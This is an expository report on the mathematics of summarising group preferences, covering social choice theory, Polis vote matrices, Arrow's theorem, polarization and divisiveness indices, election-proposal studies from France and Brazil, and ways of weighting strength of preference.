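# Summarising disagreement in large groups: the mathematics and its use in collective decisions

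## What a large group's preferences look like as data

When a large group judges a set of options, the usual summary is a vote count or an average, and both hide how its members differ. Several fields have developed methods that keep more of that information. The oldest is social choice theory, the study of procedures for collective decisions, which goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda in eighteenth-century France. Other methods come from statistics and from recent work on online platforms where thousands of people can comment on one public question. All of these methods start from a record of what each person thinks.

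In this report, a participant is anyone whose preferences count, whether a voter, an expert or an official. An option is anything the group may choose or rank. A statement is a short text that participants agree or disagree with, such as "close the road at weekends".

### Rankings, approvals, ratings and votes

Preference data comes in four common forms. In a ranking, each participant orders the options from best to worst, perhaps with ties. An approval ballot is the set of options a participant says yes to, with no limit on how many. A rating gives every option a grade on an ordered scale of numbers, stars or words such as "good" and "poor". Online platforms mostly collect the fourth form, a vote of agree, disagree or pass on each statement.

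These forms carry different amounts of information. Sorting a participant's ratings produces a ranking, but the ratings can't be recovered from the ranking. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) points out, a person who finds one option good and another acceptable gives the same ranking as a person who finds the first good and the second terrible. Ratings can also be converted into approvals, but the analyst has to choose which grade is high enough to count as a yes. Researchers routinely make such conversions. For example, Faliszewski, Mertlová and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement, Diversity, and Polarization Indices for Approval Elections*, derived part of their approval data from preferences that people had expressed in other forms.

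A single process can also mix formats. In December 2024 the Taiwanese consultation platform vTaiwan collected agree, disagree and abstain votes from 104 people online. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that participants in a later workshop of 44 people in Taipei rated the divisive statements on a five-point scale before and after discussing them. The two phases ran independently, so there are two tables in different formats and no single record of the group.

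A profile is a list of all participants' preferences, with one entry per participant, whatever format the preferences take. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines profiles of rankings, approval ballots and grades this way. Even small groups have many possible profiles. Three options can be ranked in 13 ways if ties are allowed, so there are 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 possible profiles for three participants, and a rule for combining rankings must produce a result for each one.

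### The vote matrix and its empty cells

For votes on statements, the natural form of a profile is a vote matrix, a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. The best-known source of such tables is Polis, an open-source web application, first developed in 2012, in which participants write short statements and vote on each other's. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, code an agree vote as +1, a disagree vote as −1 and a pass as 0. A cell stays empty if the participant never saw the statement. A tiny example:

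| | Statement 1 | Statement 2 | Statement 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 1 | +1 | −1 | |
| Participant 2 | +1 | | 0 |
| Participant 3 | | −1 | +1 |
| Participant 4 | −1 | +1 | |

Most real matrices have far more gaps than this one. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) collected the complete vote records of 119 Polis conversations. The median conversation had 332 participants and 128 statements, and the median number of votes per participant was 32.5. When the organiser kept the set of statements small enough that participants could realistically finish, the median participant answered 93% of the statements available to them, compared with 15% in open-ended conversations, where the list kept growing. The number of votes people cast hardly differed (33 against 27 in a first session), so the main effect of a longer list is to leave more of the matrix empty.

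Many methods need a full table, so they fill the gaps with estimates. Polis uses the average of the votes in the same column. In the example, statement 1 has votes of +1, +1 and −1, so participant 3, who never saw it, receives +0.33, a mild agreement. Other systems infer a missing vote from the pattern of a participant's other votes, which *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes as a common solution. With either method, a summary of an open-ended conversation depends largely on estimated votes.

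The gaps do not fall at random either. Polis chooses the next statement for each participant by a weighted lottery, and one factor in the weight is the share of agree votes so far, smoothed by adding one to the agree votes and two to the total, and then squared. After ten votes, a statement with unanimous agreement has a smoothed share of 11/12 and a statement with unanimous disagreement has 1/12. With everything else equal, the popular statement therefore carries 11² = 121 times the weight, as Gelauff worked out from the source code. Unpopular statements should end up with emptier columns. (The lottery ignored popularity before 2018, and did so again from March 2025 to July 2026 because of a bug.)

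Some of the filled cells are doubtful too, because Polis automatically records the author of a statement as agreeing with it. Gelauff used authors' other votes to predict their positions on their own statements, and predicted disagreement in 18.5% of the 6,980 cases with enough data. These predictions are rough, but people do sometimes submit statements they oppose, perhaps to see how others respond.

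### Choosing an outcome and describing differences

People use profiles for two tasks. The first is choosing, where a rule takes the profile and returns either a winning option or a ranking of all the options for the whole group. The second is describing how the participants differ, without picking a winner. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, makes the same distinction between online platforms that add a vote to the discussion and those, such as Polis, that only gather and organise views. Polis's developers also treat its output as a description, which Small and colleagues call a map for use in later processes.

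Two groups can have the same vote totals on every question and still be divided in different ways. Suppose 100 people vote on five yes-or-no questions and each question passes by 60 to 40. The same 60 people may have won every time, or the majorities may have shifted so that each person won three times and lost twice. A rule that counts the votes on each question gives the same outcomes in both cases, although only the first group contains a permanent minority.

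### The majority cycle

Choosing looks like the easier task, but it runs into trouble with as few as three people and three options. Suppose three people must decide how a town should spend a bequest, and they rank the options as follows:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | library | park | pool |
| Person 2 | park | pool | library |
| Person 3 | pool | library | park |

Persons 1 and 3 prefer the library to the park, persons 1 and 2 prefer the park to the pool, and persons 2 and 3 prefer the pool to the library, each by a majority of two to one. These majority preferences form a cycle, even though each person's own ranking is consistent. Condorcet published this paradox in 1785.

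A cycle gives power to whoever sets the agenda. If the group votes first on library against park and then puts the winner up against the pool, the pool wins. If it starts with park against pool, the library wins the second vote, and if it starts with pool against library, the park wins.

If every possible profile were equally likely, cycles would be probable in large electorates, and more so with more options. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even small systematic departures from that assumption can make cycles much rarer. They cannot occur if the number of participants is odd, the options lie along a single line, such as a tax rate from low to high, and each participant likes options less the further they are from a personal favourite. The option that beats all others is then the median participant's favourite, as Duncan Black proved in 1948.

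### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting on pairs is only one rule, and another might do better. The economist Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 what any rule for combining rankings could achieve. He set five conditions, here in their modern form:

- The rule gives an answer for every possible combination of rankings (unrestricted domain).
- The answer is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle (social ordering).
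- If every participant puts one option above another, so does the group ranking (weak Pareto).
- The group's order of any two options depends only on how participants order those two, whatever they think of the rest (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- There is no participant whose strict preferences always become the group's (nondictatorship).

Arrow proved that with more than two options, no rule for combining voters' rankings can meet all five of these conditions: it works for any set of individual rankings, always produces a group ranking, places one option above another when every voter does, orders any two options using only how voters rank those two, and does not always follow the same single voter. Pairwise majority voting meets every condition except that it does not always produce a ranking. Borda's method, which gives options points for their position in each voter's ranking,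 always produces a group ranking, but its order for two options can depend on where voters place the others.

Three people rank four options, each giving four points to their first choice, three to the second, two to the third and one to the last. Person 1 ranks library, park, pool, market, and persons 2 and 3 rank park, library, pool, market. The park wins with 3 + 4 + 4 = 11 points to the library's 4 + 3 + 3 = 10. If person 1 then moves the park to the bottom, everyone still ranks the library and the park in the same order, but the park drops to 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 points and the library wins.

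The theorem shows that every rule breaks a condition for some profile, but not how often this happens or how much it matters. The political scientist William Riker therefore seems to have gone too far in concluding from it that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. Arrow called his conditions value judgments, and critics most often attack the fourth, since views about a third option on the ballot may well be relevant. A group therefore cannot defend its rule for combining rankings by mathematics alone, and has to say which condition it is willing to give up.

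Ratings avoid Arrow's theorem, which covers only rankings. Suppose each option's collective grade is its median grade, the middle one when all its grades are sorted. An option graded excellent, good, good, poor and poor then gets a collective grade of good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that, with an odd number of participants, ordering the options by median grade satisfies all five conditions, restated for grades. This approach requires assuming that "good" means roughly the same to everyone. If participants may have very different standards for awarding a grade, an impossibility result closely related to Arrow's applies.

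### One hundred residents and a riverside road

Approvals avoid cycles too, since every option simply receives a number. They can still mislead about a group. Suppose a town council asks 100 residents which of five statements about a riverside road they approve. The residents fall into two groups, 60 people in group 1 and 40 in group 2. (On a real platform an algorithm would have to find such opinion groups from the votes.)

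| Statement | Group 1 (60) | Group 2 (40) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A "close it to cars permanently" | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| B "close it at weekends" | 57 | 6 | 63 |
| C "build a separate cycle lane" | 33 | 24 | 57 |
| D "keep it open on weekdays" | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| E "close it on summer evenings" | 57 | 4 | 61 |

The approval rate of a statement is the share of a group that agrees with it. For B, it is 57/60 (95%) in group 1 and 6/40 (15%) in group 2. In the individual rows, the four people in group 2 who approve E also approve B, and the same three people in group 1 reject both.

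The order by total approval is B (63), E (61), A (60), C (57), D (40). If the council wants a short list of three, it will probably take B, E and A. Everyone in group 1 approves A, so everyone there approves something on the list. In group 2, nobody approves A, six people approve B, and the four who approve E are among those six. The other 34 residents approve nothing on the list, although all of them approve D. A guarantee called justified representation rules out a list like this one.

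The totals alone would not have revealed the problem, because 63, 61 and 60 approvals for B, E and A are consistent with anywhere from 0 to 37 residents approving none of them. Adding the split by group narrows the range to between 30 and 34, but only the individual rows of the vote matrix give the exact figure.

### What a method can return

A council can't read thousands of rows of data, so a method has to summarise them. Grossi distinguishes four kinds of output for online deliberation: a representative set of contributions, a ranking of contributions, a landscape that places people or ideas in a space, and a text that condenses what people wrote. Research on grading adds collective ratings, and research on disagreement adds single numbers, such as the indices of Faliszewski and colleagues, which measure from 0 to 1 how much a group agrees, spreads out or splits into camps.

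For the riverside road, the council could use a number to measure how divided the residents are, but the number wouldn't show what they disagree about. A map would show 100 dots, close together where people voted alike. A list would contain a few of the five statements, and a text would be a new proposal, perhaps one that no resident had written. For a collective rating, the council would have to ask for grades instead of approvals, and could then report one grade for each statement.

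## Measuring how much and in what way people disagree

The shortest summary of a divided group is a single number. To compute one, an analyst needs a way to say how far apart any two participants are. For rankings, the usual measure is the swap distance, also known as the Kendall tau distance, which is the number of pairs of options that two rankings put in opposite order. The rankings a-b-c and a-c-b differ only over b and c, so they are 1 apart. The rankings a-b-c and c-b-a differ over all three pairs, so they are 3 apart. With m options there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, and no two rankings can be further apart than that. (The name comes from the fact that the same number of swaps between neighbouring options turns one ranking into the other.)

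Swap distance gives every pair equal weight, so a dispute over first and second place adds 1, as does a dispute over the bottom two. *Measuring Differences of Opinion* (Nana Noumi, Pongou and Tchantcho, 2025) describes a wider family of measures in which some disagreements can weigh more than others.

### Representative rankings

A Kemeny ranking, named after the mathematician John Kemeny, is a ranking with the smallest total swap distance to all the participants' rankings. In the previous section, three people had to spend a bequest, and their majority preferences formed a cycle. The ranking library-park-pool is person 1's own, so its distance to person 1 is 0. Its distance to each of the other two people is 2, for a total of 4. The rankings of persons 2 and 3 also have totals of 4, and the three rankings that nobody holds have totals of 5. Kemeny's method always produces a proper ranking,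 even when majorities cycle, but here three rankings tie.

One representative ranking describes a group with two camps badly. Faliszewski, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections*, therefore allow k of them. Each participant counts only the distance to the nearest representative, and the k-Kemeny distance, written κₖ, is the smallest total that any choice of k rankings can achieve. If half the group holds a-b-c and the other half c-b-a, then two representatives fit everybody perfectly and κ₂ is 0. (A later section looks at how fast the distance falls as representatives are added.)

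They then compare three indices. Write n for the number of participants and M for the number of pairs of options, m(m − 1)/2.

- The agreement index, which is older than their paper, takes each pair of options, subtracts the smaller share of participants from the larger, and averages the result over all pairs: A = average of |share preferring x to y − share preferring y to x|.
- The polarization index is the drop in total distance from one representative ranking to two, scaled so that the highest possible value is 1: P = 2(κ₁ − κ₂) / (n × M).
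- The diversity index adds up the distances for every number of representatives, with less weight on the later ones: D = (κ₁ + κ₂/2 + κ₃/3 + … + κₙ/n) / (n × M).

Suppose six people each hold a different one of the six possible rankings of a, b and c. Whichever ranking is the representative, the six people are at distances 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 from it, so κ₁ = 9. The best two representatives are a ranking and its reverse. Each of the four other people is then 1 away from one of them, so κ₂ = 4. Each further representative reduces the total by 1, so κ₃ to κ₆ are 3, 2, 1 and 0. The polarization index is 2 × (9 − 4)/18 = 5/9, and the diversity index is (9 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.2)/18, or about 0.71.

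Now suppose three of the six people hold a-b-c and three hold c-b-a. The distance to a single representative is 9 again, but two representatives reduce it to 0.

| Population | Agreement | Polarization | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone holds a-b-c | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Half hold a-b-c, half c-b-a | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| All six rankings equally common | 0 | 5/9 | 0.71 |

The agreement index is 0 in both of the divided populations, because each splits 50 to 50 on every pair of options. Before 2023, some researchers used one minus this index to measure diversity and others used it to measure polarization. Faliszewski and colleagues object that it measures only how much disagreement there is, not diversity or polarization. One minus the index is close to the first term of their own series. If majority preferences contain no cycle, A = 1 − 2κ₁/(n × M).

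A polarization of 5/9 looks high for a group with no camps. It arises because every ranking in that group has its exact reverse, so a second representative always helps somewhat. The effect shrinks as options are added. For a population that holds all rankings equally, the index is 0.232 with 8 options, 0.13 with 20 and 0.024 with 500, so it is only safe to compare polarization between groups that judged the same number of options. The diversity index scales worse because it has no fixed maximum. Its value for a population with all rankings grows slightly faster than the number of options, and a group of ordinary size cannot come near that value, because 8 options already have 40,320 rankings. Faliszewski and colleagues say a better normalisation is desirable.

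The polarization index also depends on the sizes of the camps. If two camps hold exactly opposite rankings and the smaller one has a share s of the participants, the index equals 2s, so a 5% minority produces a value of only 0.1. That seems right if polarization means an even split. But two equal camps that hardly differ could also produce 0.1, and the index doesn't distinguish between these cases.

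The variance of survey ratings on single questions can be high when everyone answers at random, and low when two groups mildly but consistently disagree about everything. To distinguish these cases, *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering* (Young, Ackland and colleagues, 2026) divides respondents into two clusters and reports how far apart the clusters are, how spread out each one is, and how equal they are in size. Young and colleagues find that polarization increased in American election surveys from 1988 to 2024, mainly because the clusters moved apart between 2008 and 2020.

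All measures based on representative rankings are hard to compute. Finding a single Kemeny ranking is NP-hard even with four participants, so no known method stays fast as the number of options grows. It becomes easy if preferences are single-peaked, which, as the previous section described, means that the options lie along one line and majorities cannot cycle. But *Diversity of Structured Domains via k-Kemeny Scores* (Faliszewski, Sornat and colleagues, 2025) proves that finding two representatives is NP-hard even for single-peaked preferences.

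Researchers avoid this problem by considering only rankings that some participant actually submitted. This restriction can at most double the total distance, because the member of each group closest to the ideal representative can replace it, and nobody in the group is then more than twice as far from the replacement as from the ideal. Even this smaller search is NP-hard, so Faliszewski and colleagues used faster approximate methods in their 2023 experiments with 8 options and 96 participants. One method starts with k submitted rankings and repeatedly swaps one of them for another submitted ranking, as long as the swap reduces the total distance. The result is guaranteed only to be at most ten times the optimum.

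### Which option people disagree about

An index for the whole group does not identify the options that cause the disagreement. Two other measures give each option its own number. Rank variance is the ordinary statistical variance of an option's position:

Var(a) = average of (rank of a − mean rank of a)²

Divisiveness comes from Navarrete, Macedo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Political Divisiveness using Online Participation data*. To find the divisiveness of a, the analyst takes another option b and separates the participants who prefer a to b from those who prefer b to a. The gap between a's scores in these two groups shows how differently they see it. Repeating this for every other option and averaging the gaps gives the divisiveness. Any scoring rule will do, and with Borda points the gap is simply a difference in mean rank:

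Div(a) = average over all other options b of |mean rank of a among those who prefer b − mean rank of a among those who prefer a|

For example, two populations each rank three options, a, b and c. In the mixed population, all six rankings are equally common. In the split population, a quarter of the participants hold each of the rankings a-b-c, a-c-b, b-c-a and c-b-a, so half rank a first and half rank it last. In both populations, participants are evenly divided over which option they prefer in every pair, so both populations have an agreement index of 0.

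The mean rank of a is 2 in both the mixed and the split population. In the mixed population, a is ranked first, second and third equally often, so its rank variance is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/3. In the split population, a is always ranked first or third, one place from the mean, so its rank variance is 1.

To calculate the divisiveness of a, we compare the mean rank it gets from people who prefer it to b with the mean rank it gets from people who prefer b. In the mixed population, the first group holds the rankings a-b-c, a-c-b and c-a-b, so its mean rank for a is 4/3. The second group's mean rank for a is 8/3, so the gap is 4/3. Comparing a with c gives the same gap. In the split population, everyone who prefers a to b ranks a first and everyone else ranks it last, so the gap is 2. Both rank variance and divisiveness also show that people in the split population disagree most about a, since b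 has a rank variance of only 1/2 and a divisiveness of 1. In the mixed population, all three options have the same rank variance and the same divisiveness.

The polarization index responds less strongly, rising from 5/9 in the mixed population to 2/3 in the split one, because each camp is divided over b and c. It reaches 1 only if each camp agrees on a full ranking, as when half the participants rank the options a-b-c and the other half rank them c-b-a.

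### Why comparing two options at a time is not enough

Surveys often ask people to compare two options at a time because such questions are easy. But the combined answers cannot distinguish the mixed population from the split one, however many people respond, because every comparison comes out 50 to 50 in both. In *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements*, Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues (2026) investigate which questions can distinguish them.

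They use what they call a plurality matrix. It has a row for every set of two or more options, and the row gives the share of participants who like each option best within that set. For the two example populations it looks like this:

| Set | Mixed population | Split population |
|---|---|---|
| a, b | a 1/2, b 1/2 | a 1/2, b 1/2 |
| a, c | a 1/2, c 1/2 | a 1/2, c 1/2 |
| b, c | b 1/2, c 1/2 | b 1/2, c 1/2 |
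| a, b, c | a 1/3, b 1/3, c 1/3 | a 1/2, b 1/4, c 1/4 |

The populations differ only in the last row, and both rank variance and divisiveness depend on rows of that size. An option's rank depends on how many others it beats. How much the rank varies therefore depends on whether the wins come together, that is, whether the people who put a above b are the same people who put it above c. The share who do both is exactly the share who like a best of the three. If p(ab) is the share who prefer a to b and p(abc) the share who like a best among a, b and c, then

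Var(a) = sum over b of p(ab) × (1 − p(ab)) + sum over b and c of (p(abc) − p(ab) × p(ac))

where the last sum counts each pair b, c twice, once in each order. The part that uses only pairs is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 for both populations. The part that uses triples is 2 × (1/3 − 1/4) = 1/6 in the mixed population and 2 × (1/2 − 1/4) = 1/2 in the split one. The totals are 2/3 and 1, as before.

Calculating divisiveness similarly requires knowing what share of the people who prefer a to b also prefer a to c. That share is p(abc)/p(ab), which is 2/3 in the mixed population and 1 in the split one.

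Populations can differ even when they match on every pair and triple. Suppose there are five options. In one population, a is in each of the five places for 20% of participants. In another, it is first for 15%, second for 35%, third for 5%, fourth for 25% and last for 20%. In both populations the other options fill the remaining places at random. The two populations have identical entries for all pairs and triples, so a also has the same rank variance and divisiveness in both. The entries first differ for sets of four, where a is the favourite of 25% of participants in one population and 23.75% in the other. Ouaguenouni and colleagues prove that for any size of set, there are populations that match on all sets up to that size and differ on sets one option larger.

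Sets of four are enough to compute the skewness of an option's ranks, which indicates whether most people place it near the top with a few far below, or the other way round. In a 2017 online survey on the French presidential election, Marine Le Pen and Jean-Luc Mélenchon both had a high rank variance, but their ranks were concentrated at opposite ends of the scale. The analysis covered only people who ranked all 22 candidates, a group that probably under-represented Le Pen's supporters. The polarization and diversity indices can't in general be computed from the plurality matrix, however large the sets, so an organiser who wants them has to collect and keep complete individual rankings.

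In two special cases, pairwise comparisons are enough to work out what share of people rank each option first. One is when preferences are single-peaked. If a, b and c lie in that order along a line, nobody ranks b last, so nobody prefers both a and c to b. If 40% of the group prefer a to b and 25% prefer c to b, b must be the favourite of the remaining 35%. In larger sets, only the comparisons between an option and its two neighbours on the line matter. However, the analyst has to know the order of the options along the line in advance, which is rarely the case.

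The other case is the Plackett–Luce model, in which every option has a strength and each participant's ranking is built by random draws. The first draw picks the top option with probability proportional to strength, and each later draw picks the next option in the same way from those that remain. With three options, if two thirds of people prefer a to b and two thirds prefer a to c, then a is twice as strong as each of the others and is the favourite of 2/(2 + 1 + 1) = 1/2 of the participants.

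An organiser should be careful with these shortcuts, because each assumes something about whether there are camps. Suppose every comparison between a, b and c comes out 50 to 50. Under the Plackett–Luce model, all strengths must then be equal, so all six rankings are equally common. If preferences are instead single-peaked with b in the middle, half the group must prefer a to b and the other half c to b, so half hold a-b-c and half c-b-a. The same data therefore describe either a group with no camps or a perfectly polarised one, depending on the analyst's assumption.

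### Many people with easy questions or few with hard ones

An organiser who wants the shares for triples can ask each participant for a favourite among three options, which takes two comparisons, first a against b and then the winner against c. Ouaguenouni and colleagues call this a chain. Alternatively, the organiser can ask for a ranking of a larger set, which is more work for the participant but shows their favourite in every smaller set within it. A ranking of five options covers ten triples, and a ranking of ten covers 120.

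Suppose there are ten options, and the organiser wants 95% confidence that all the shares, across all the triples, are correct to within 5 percentage points. Under their formulas, each of the 120 triples then needs 1,915 answers.

| Task for each participant | Comparisons per person | Participants needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a favourite among three options | 2 | 229,800 |
| Rank five options | 7 | 22,980 |
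| Rank all ten options | 22 | 1,915 |

Full rankings also need the fewest comparisons in total, about 42,000 against 460,000 for chains. These figures are worst-case guarantees, so smaller samples would often be enough. But the calculation assumes that people answer the twenty-second comparison as carefully as the first, which seems optimistic. Chains probably suit a website with a very large audience that stays for a minute, while full rankings suit a panel of a few thousand committed people.

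Adding inferred answers to those given directly in a chain biases the results, because some people's preferences lead to more inferences than others'. For example, if a beats b and then c beats a, the participant must also prefer c to b. Ouaguenouni and colleagues give the example of a population in which half rank the options a-c-b and half b-c-a, so exactly half prefer c to a. A chain over all three options always shows how a and c compare for people whose favourite is a, but for those whose favourite is b, it does so only when a and c are compared first. An estimate that includes the inferred answers would put the share who prefer c to a at one quarter.

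### When a small minority makes an option divisive

Rank variance and divisiveness agreed in the example with three options, but they can also give opposite results. Ouaguenouni and colleagues compute both for an option among 15:

| Where participants rank the option | Rank variance | Divisiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Half first, half last | 49 | 14 |
| 5% first, 95% last | 9.31 | 14 |
| All places equally common | 18.67 | 5.33 |

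With 15 options, the highest possible rank variance is 49 and the highest possible divisiveness is 14. By rank variance, the option that 95% of people rank last is less contested than one whose position is random, but by divisiveness it is as contested as an option that splits the population in half. This is because divisiveness compares the average view in one group with the average view in the other, regardless of how many people each group contains.

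*Measuring and Controlling Divisiveness in Rank Aggregation* (Colley, Grandi and colleagues, 2023) adds a correction for the size of each side. It multiplies each gap by a weight, (4 × share who prefer a × share who prefer b)^α, where the analyst chooses α from 0 to 1. With α = 0 this is the original measure. With α = 1 the weight is 1 for an even split and falls towards 0 as one side shrinks. For the 5% minority it is 4 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.19, which reduces the divisiveness from 14 to 2.66. The even splits in the other two rows keep their values, so the three cases are now in the same order as under rank variance.

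The choice of α can change which option is rated most divisive. In one of their examples, ten people rank six options. Nine rank option b first and one ranks it last. Option a is second for five people and second to last for the other five. On a scale from 0 to 1, the unweighted divisiveness is 1 for b and 0.49 for a. With α = 1, it is 0.36 for b and 0.41 for a.

I would not call either setting wrong, since they answer different questions.

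An organiser who wants to find concerns that the majority has overlooked should leave the weight out. One who wants to know whether the public is evenly split should use α = 1, or simply rank variance.

Unweighted divisiveness is also fragile. In simulations with 100 participants and more than ten options, Colley and colleagues randomly deleted 10 to 20% of the pairwise comparisons. The correlation between the original and new orders of options by divisiveness fell below 0.5. Fake participants can also distort the order. An attacker can make an option look divisive by submitting copies of the group's overall ranking, with that option moved to the top in half of them and to the bottom in the other half. In simulations with eight options, adding about 35% more participants in this way made the least divisive option the most divisive. That many new accounts might be noticed on a busy site, but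 a more sophisticated attack might need fewer.

### Proposals from the 2022 French and Brazilian elections

The largest test of divisiveness on real political questions comes from the study that introduced the measure. Navarrete and colleagues built two websites where people could put together their own government programme. The French site opened on 29 March 2022, two weeks before the first round of the presidential election, with 120 proposals from the twelve candidates. The Brazilian site opened four days before the first round there, with 67 proposals from six candidates. Visitors did not see which candidate had made a proposal. In France they saw four to six proposals at a time, approved or rejected each one, and then ranked those they had approved. Some Brazilian participants followed similar steps, and others compared two proposals at a time.

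Fewer than 2,000 people took part in France and about 750 in Brazil. They were volunteers, mostly male, highly educated and left-leaning, so the results don't describe either country's electorate.

The researchers turned the rankings into pairwise comparisons and measured a proposal's popularity by its win percentage, the share of its comparisons that it won. They measured its divisiveness by the average difference in its win percentage between people who preferred it to some other proposal and people who preferred the other one. In France, more hospital staff and a higher minimum wage were among the most popular proposals. The most divisive was a constituent assembly to found a Sixth Republic (53.6 points), which was 11th in popularity, followed by a promise not to send French soldiers to Ukraine, which was 89th. In Brazil, the most divisive proposals were repealing the cap on public spending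 (70.7 points) and expanding privatisation (67.8 points).

Popularity explained less than 3% of the variation in divisiveness in France and about 12% in Brazil. Navarrete and colleagues conclude that divisiveness adds information to a popularity ranking, and suggest using it to find topics for deliberation or bargaining. The low correlation is weak evidence for this conclusion, because random noise would also be uncorrelated with popularity. Participants' self-reported political orientation provides better evidence. Privatisation in Brazil had a win percentage of 12% on the left and 74.9% on the right, and the divisiveness measure had identified it as divisive without using any data on political orientation. In both countries, proposals on which left and right differed more tended to have higher divisiveness.

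Some of the results may reflect the small-minority effect, because the study used the unweighted measure. In Brazil, investment in the armed forces ranked third in divisiveness and last of 67 proposals in popularity. In France, restoring the National School of Administration ranked fourth in divisiveness and 117th of 120 in popularity. A few enthusiasts among many indifferent people could produce this pattern. The French rankings also contain only proposals that the participant had already approved. Someone who rejected a proposal had no influence on its divisiveness, so the measure there captures disagreement over priorities more than disagreement over whether to do something at all.

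The divisiveness ranking was also much less stable than the popularity ranking. It needed about 300,000 comparisons to come as close to its final order as the popularity ranking did with 40,000. When the French site showed participants the same pair again, they gave the same order only 79% of the time. The most serious problem is that the divisiveness ranking depends heavily on the scoring method. In the supplement, the researchers replaced win percentage with Elo, the rating system used in chess. The popularity rankings hardly changed, with correlations between the two methods of 0.93 in France and 0.97 in Brazil, but the divisiveness rankings were unrelated, with correlations of −0.09 and −0.01. An organiser should therefore check any list of the most divisive proposals against a second scoring method before building a debate around it. The gaps between left and right are more trustworthy,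 since they are simply differences in win percentage between groups that participants identified with.

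## Weighing strength of feeling, and the incentive to exaggerate

A ranking shows which of two options a participant prefers, but not by how much. If two people mildly prefer an option and a third would suffer badly under it, a majority vote still picks that option. To count strength of feeling, a group needs a way to measure it in each participant and to compare the measurements between people. Counting it also gives everyone a reason to exaggerate how strongly they feel.

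### What a rating can measure

Dyer and Sarin (1979), in *Group Preference Aggregation Rules Based on Strength of Preference*, ask each participant to rank the differences between options by size. For example, a resident might say that getting a park instead of a pool would be a bigger improvement than getting a library instead of the park. Dyer and Sarin call a set of numbers that reproduces all such answers a measurable value function. If the resident finds the two improvements equally large, and the analyst gives the pool 0 and the library 10, the park must get 5. With options such as budgets, where there is always another option between any two, the participant can keep halving the gaps until every option has a number.

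The other common method uses lotteries. The resident chooses between a guaranteed park and a gamble that gives the library with probability p and otherwise the pool. The value of p at which they are indifferent is the park's utility on a scale from 0 to 1. Dyer and Sarin warn that the two methods need not give related answers. A cautious person might place the park exactly halfway between the pool and the library, but demand a 70% chance of the library before giving up a guaranteed park. The lottery method then gives 0.7 instead of 0.5, because its result also reflects the person's dislike of risk.

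Ordering differences therefore seems the better method for decisions without much uncertainty, but the questions are hard to answer. Visitors to the French election site sometimes gave inconsistent answers even when they compared just two proposals, and comparing two differences is harder.

NASA scientists used data on strength of preference in the 1970s to plan the mission that became Voyager. *An Actual Application of Collective Choice Theory to the Selection of Trajectories* (Dyer and Miles, 1976) describes how about eighty scientists in eleven teams had to choose trajectories for two spacecraft. Each team ranked 32 candidate pairs and gave each one a utility value. The scientists consulted these data, along with statistics based on rules for combining them, and then chose a pair themselves.

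Barzilai (2006) argues in *On the Mathematical Modelling of Measurement* that the ratio of two ratings is undefined because nobody has established an absolute zero for preference, while the ratio of two differences between ratings is meaningful. Temperatures in degrees Celsius have the same limitation. Suppose someone rates three options 8, 6 and 2. Adding 2 to each rating describes the same preferences but changes the ratio of the first to the last from 4 to 2.5. The difference between the first two ratings is half the difference between the last two, both before and after the change.

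If an analyst ranks options by adding up participants' ratings, one person shifting their whole scale doesn't affect the ranking, because every option's total changes by the same amount. If the analyst multiplies the ratings instead, the same shift can change the ranking. For example, if two people rate x at 1 and 9, and both rate y at 4, the products are 9 for x and 16 for y. If the first person adds 10 to both ratings, the products become 99 and 56, and x ranks above y.

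Adding scores is unreliable if one scale is stretched. *Unique Preference Aggregation in Design and Decision Making* (Wolfert, 2026) shows this for criteria instead of people. An analyst compares two jobs, weighting growth at 60% and salary at 40%. Job A scores 15 for growth and pays 50,000, and job B scores 20 and pays 45,000. The weighted mean favours job A by 20,009 to 18,012. If salaries are entered in thousands, it favours job B by 30 to 29.

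Wolfert converts each criterion to z-scores, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, before taking the weighted mean, so that units don't matter. But with only two options, every z-score is +1 or −1 however large the gap was, so all information about strength is lost. Wolfert also presents z-scores as the only valid choice, which seems too strong. Dividing by the range from worst to best preserves ratios of differences equally well, and in his main example it ties two options that the z-scores separate.

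### Comparing one person's points with another's

Suppose three people rate two options out of 10. The last column shows each option's total after each person's ratings are rescaled so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Sum of points | Sum after stretching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 6 | 6 | 1 | 13 | 2 |
| y | 5 | 5 | 9 | 19 | 1 |

Suppose a majority prefers x to y, but y has the higher points total. If every voter's scores are stretched to the ends of the scale, x wins, because with two options stretching always gives the same result as a majority vote.

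An advantage of majority voting is that nobody needs to compare strengths of feeling, but it maximises total satisfaction only if everyone has the same amount at stake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey showed that when stakes differ, votes should be weighted in proportion to them. If two people with weight 1 prefer x and one person with weight 8 prefers y, then y wins. To set these weights, someone first has to know each person's stake.

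Adding up points from the ratings assumes that a point means the same to everyone. But Persons 1 and 2 may just tend to avoid extreme ratings. Kenneth Arrow thought that comparing strength of feeling between people was meaningless. Such comparisons are easier to defend if the ratings describe something observable, such as a loss of income, than if they describe private feelings.

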